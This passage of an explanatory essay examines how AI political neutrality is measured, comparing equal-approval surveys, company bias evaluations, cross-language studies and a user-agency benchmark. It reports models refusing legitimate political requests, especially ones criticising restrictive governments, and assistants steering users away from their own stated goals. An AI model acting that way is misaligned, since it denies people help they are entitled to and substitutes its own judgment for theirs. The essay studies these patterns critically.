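They also appeal to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Someone who didn't know whether she would support or oppose the road would have no reason to favour either side's approval.

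The main objection is that conflicts are rarely between equals. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and others argue that treating unequal groups identically preserves the inequality. Stray and colleagues reply that weaker groups are often smaller, and equal approval gives each member of a smaller group more weight. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has the power.

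Giving each side equal weight regardless of size helps many minorities, but small groups can also be powerful. If 200 people with a stake in the construction firm face 9,800 residents, and the two sides count equally, each of the 200 gets 49 times the weight of a resident. The argument about driving people away is better, but it is an argument for peace, and an opponent who thinks the road is unjust may not want an answer designed to keep the builders comfortable.

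The wording of the survey also matters. Stray first proposed asking people whether an answer fairly includes their view, among others. The reported results of the large test mainly cover whether people approved of the answer. Responses to the two kinds of statement were strongly correlated, but moving from a one-sided answer to a balanced one affected them differently, and lowered agreement that the answer was fair by 2% at most. People seem able to call an answer fair while liking it less, so a company that trained on approval would partly be rewarding answers for being liked.

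For some questions, even the most neutral answer available may win little approval. Stray guesses that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might be approved by only 20% of people on each side.

### When one side has its facts wrong

The test covered questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and deliberately avoided questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Stray and colleagues expect their standard to encourage accuracy anyway, because each side will object to misleading claims from the other. The study didn't test this hypothesis.

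The formula should work when at least one side knows the truth and cares about it. If an answer exaggerates the road's benefits, the road's opponents will notice and mark the answer down. But suppose the road will cost £40 million and most of its supporters believe it will cost £10 million. They may see an answer with the true figure as biased. A vague reference to "significant costs" could win more approval from supporters without losing much from opponents, and the formula would rank it higher. If neither side knows a fact, neither will mark an answer down for leaving it out.

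A designer can avoid this by requiring accuracy first and applying equal approval only to answers that pass. That seems right, but part of the dispute then moves to deciding which questions are factual, and people who disagree about policy often disagree about which sources to believe. Stray himself hesitates over whether a chatbot should give a flat-earther's best arguments, and notes that it would be tiresome to hedge about something so well established.

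### How developers measure their own neutrality

AI companies have mostly measured neutrality with other AI models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A version of GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
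- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side without being asked to
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Heated questions produced the most bias, and heated liberal questions produced more than heated conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 200 were political, up to 2% of the political responses could be biased.

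Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of opposite requests, such as essays for and against the same policy, to check whether a model helped equally well with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, and its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the grades are right.

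Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and another grader disagreed about some pairs of replies. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most over Llama 4.

The table compares Anthropic's results with the approval gaps from Stray and colleagues. The approval study used newer models from every company except Meta.

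| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | Conservative minus liberal approval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | −7 |
| xAI | 96% | −1 |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | −6 |
| OpenAI | 89% | −12 |
| Meta | 66% | −10 |

The tests produce different rankings because they measure different things. Anthropic tested whether a model helps both sides when each asks for help. Stray and colleagues tested how both sides react to the same answer. A model could write equally good leaflets for the road's supporters and opponents, and still give a default answer that opponents like better. For a tool that takes each user's goal as given, Anthropic's paired test is more relevant.

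An even-handed assistant isn't necessarily a helpful one, either. One of the traits Anthropic has used in training Claude is a commitment not to write rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda". An assistant that followed this strictly would turn away campaigners on both sides of the road dispute. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should also make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, so how much it would help campaigners depends largely on when a strong case counts as propaganda.

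Meta concentrated on refusals and political lean. According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, the company reported that Llama 4 refused to discuss debated topics 2% of the time, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta also reported that Llama 4 refused unequally in under 1% of cases and showed a strong political lean half as often as before, at a rate comparable to Grok's. Anthropic's test found that Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, the most of any model tested. The 2% and 9% figures could both be correct, because the companies used different prompts.

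Meta's choice of which bias to address was political. 404 Media quotes the company as saying that leading models "historically have leaned left" and contrasts this concern with research on how AI discriminates by race, gender and nationality. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI questioned Meta's other goal, reducing refusals, in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), saying that refusals help make a model usable for many people.

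These measurements now have legal and commercial consequences. In July 2025, as Stray and colleagues note, the White House required AI from government contractors to be "ideologically neutral". The order's title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, refers to bias in only one direction. When Anthropic published its evaluation that November, Fortune (2025) reported on it in the context of the administration's growing campaign against "woke AI".

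The choice of test can bias a neutrality requirement, because different tests favor different models. An official who wanted even-handed help with opposite requests would prefer Gemini to GPT-5 and reject Llama 4. One who wanted equal approval from conservatives and liberals would choose Grok, even though both groups liked other models' answers nearly as much or more on average. A company that depends on government contracts has a reason to prefer whichever definition of neutrality the current government likes.

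### The same question in another language

OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on American politics, which both acknowledged as a limitation. OpenAI said early results suggested that its five kinds of bias were consistent across regions. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) found that the political position of a supposedly neutral text depends on the language of the request.

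The researchers had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for one side, ten for the other and ten neutral ones. A simple classifier learned to tell the model's two sides apart, then placed the model's neutral passages on a line between them. They call the average position of these neutral passages the neutral point. Each model supplies its own two extremes in each language, so nobody has to define left and right for Greek or Thai.

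The neutral point varied more between languages than between models on all 14 topics. Of the variation that followed a pattern, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a company can't remove the differences with one correction per language. The models also tended to shift together, so users can't avoid the differences by switching to a competitor.

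But only 12% of the variation was patterned. The other 88% came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language. A user's phrasing therefore matters far more than the language, which explains about 7% of all the variation, or the choice of model, which explains about 1%.

The researchers translated each phrase only once, so translation could explain part of the language effect. To check, they swapped words such as "about" and "regarding" within a language, which moved the neutral point by 0.16 on their scale. Changing the language moved it by 0.28, and changing the model moved it by 0.09. The language effect is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

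The same study graded pairs of passages for and against each position, much as Anthropic had, and judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. In uneven pairs, the "for" side, such as the side supporting environmental policies, got the better help 11.5 times as often as the "against" side.

A shift between languages isn't always a fault, because people in Thailand and Britain may disagree about different things, and an answer that wins equal approval in one country could fail to do so in the other. Maximum equal approval would allow for this if someone surveyed both countries. The neutral point can show that the answers differ, but not which is better.

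Models may also respond differently depending on which government a user criticises. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked models for flyers and poems criticising governments. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), it reports that models refused, on average, 14% of requests about places with permissive speech rules and 34% of requests about places with restrictive ones. It says applications built on these models may be inadvertently spreading some governments' restrictions on speech. A test that compares only American liberals and conservatives would not detect this difference.

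### Respecting values that look strange

All these tests measure whether a system treats political sides alike. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether a system judges its user's goals. In one of its six tests, simulated users state an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, and must choose between satisfying it and gaining something ordinary such as money. An assistant scores well if it accepts the value and helps, and badly if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit.

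A woman with two job offers might want the one from a firm called Noxon because its name is a palindrome, even though it pays £3,000 less. An assistant that tells her about the £3,000 gives her an inconvenient fact, as Weber thought a teacher should, but if it urges her to be sensible and take the better-paid job, it replaces her goal with its own.

The 25 models averaged 42%. Meta's models scored highest at 56%, followed by xAI's at 52%, and Anthropic's scored lowest at 25%. The order was nearly reversed in Anthropic's own test of political even-handedness, where Claude scored 94–95% and Llama 4 scored 66%. An assistant can treat opposing political sides equally and still push individual users towards conventional choices.

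The models date from 2025 or earlier, and another model, OpenAI's o3, did the scoring. The researchers also left out political and religious values, because these involve tradeoffs between people's well-being and can trigger safety filters. This makes the test cleaner but less informative about civic advice, since an assistant that goes along with one user's love of palindromes may still lecture another who wants to abolish planning permission.

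The benchmark doesn't always reward deference, either. In another of its tests, a user asks the assistant to make an important life decision for them, and the assistant scores higher if it hands the decision back. Sturgeon and colleagues think people keep more control of their lives that way, and they may be right. But a user who wants the assistant to choose her job, and has thought about it, also has a goal, and an assistant that does well on this test will turn her down.
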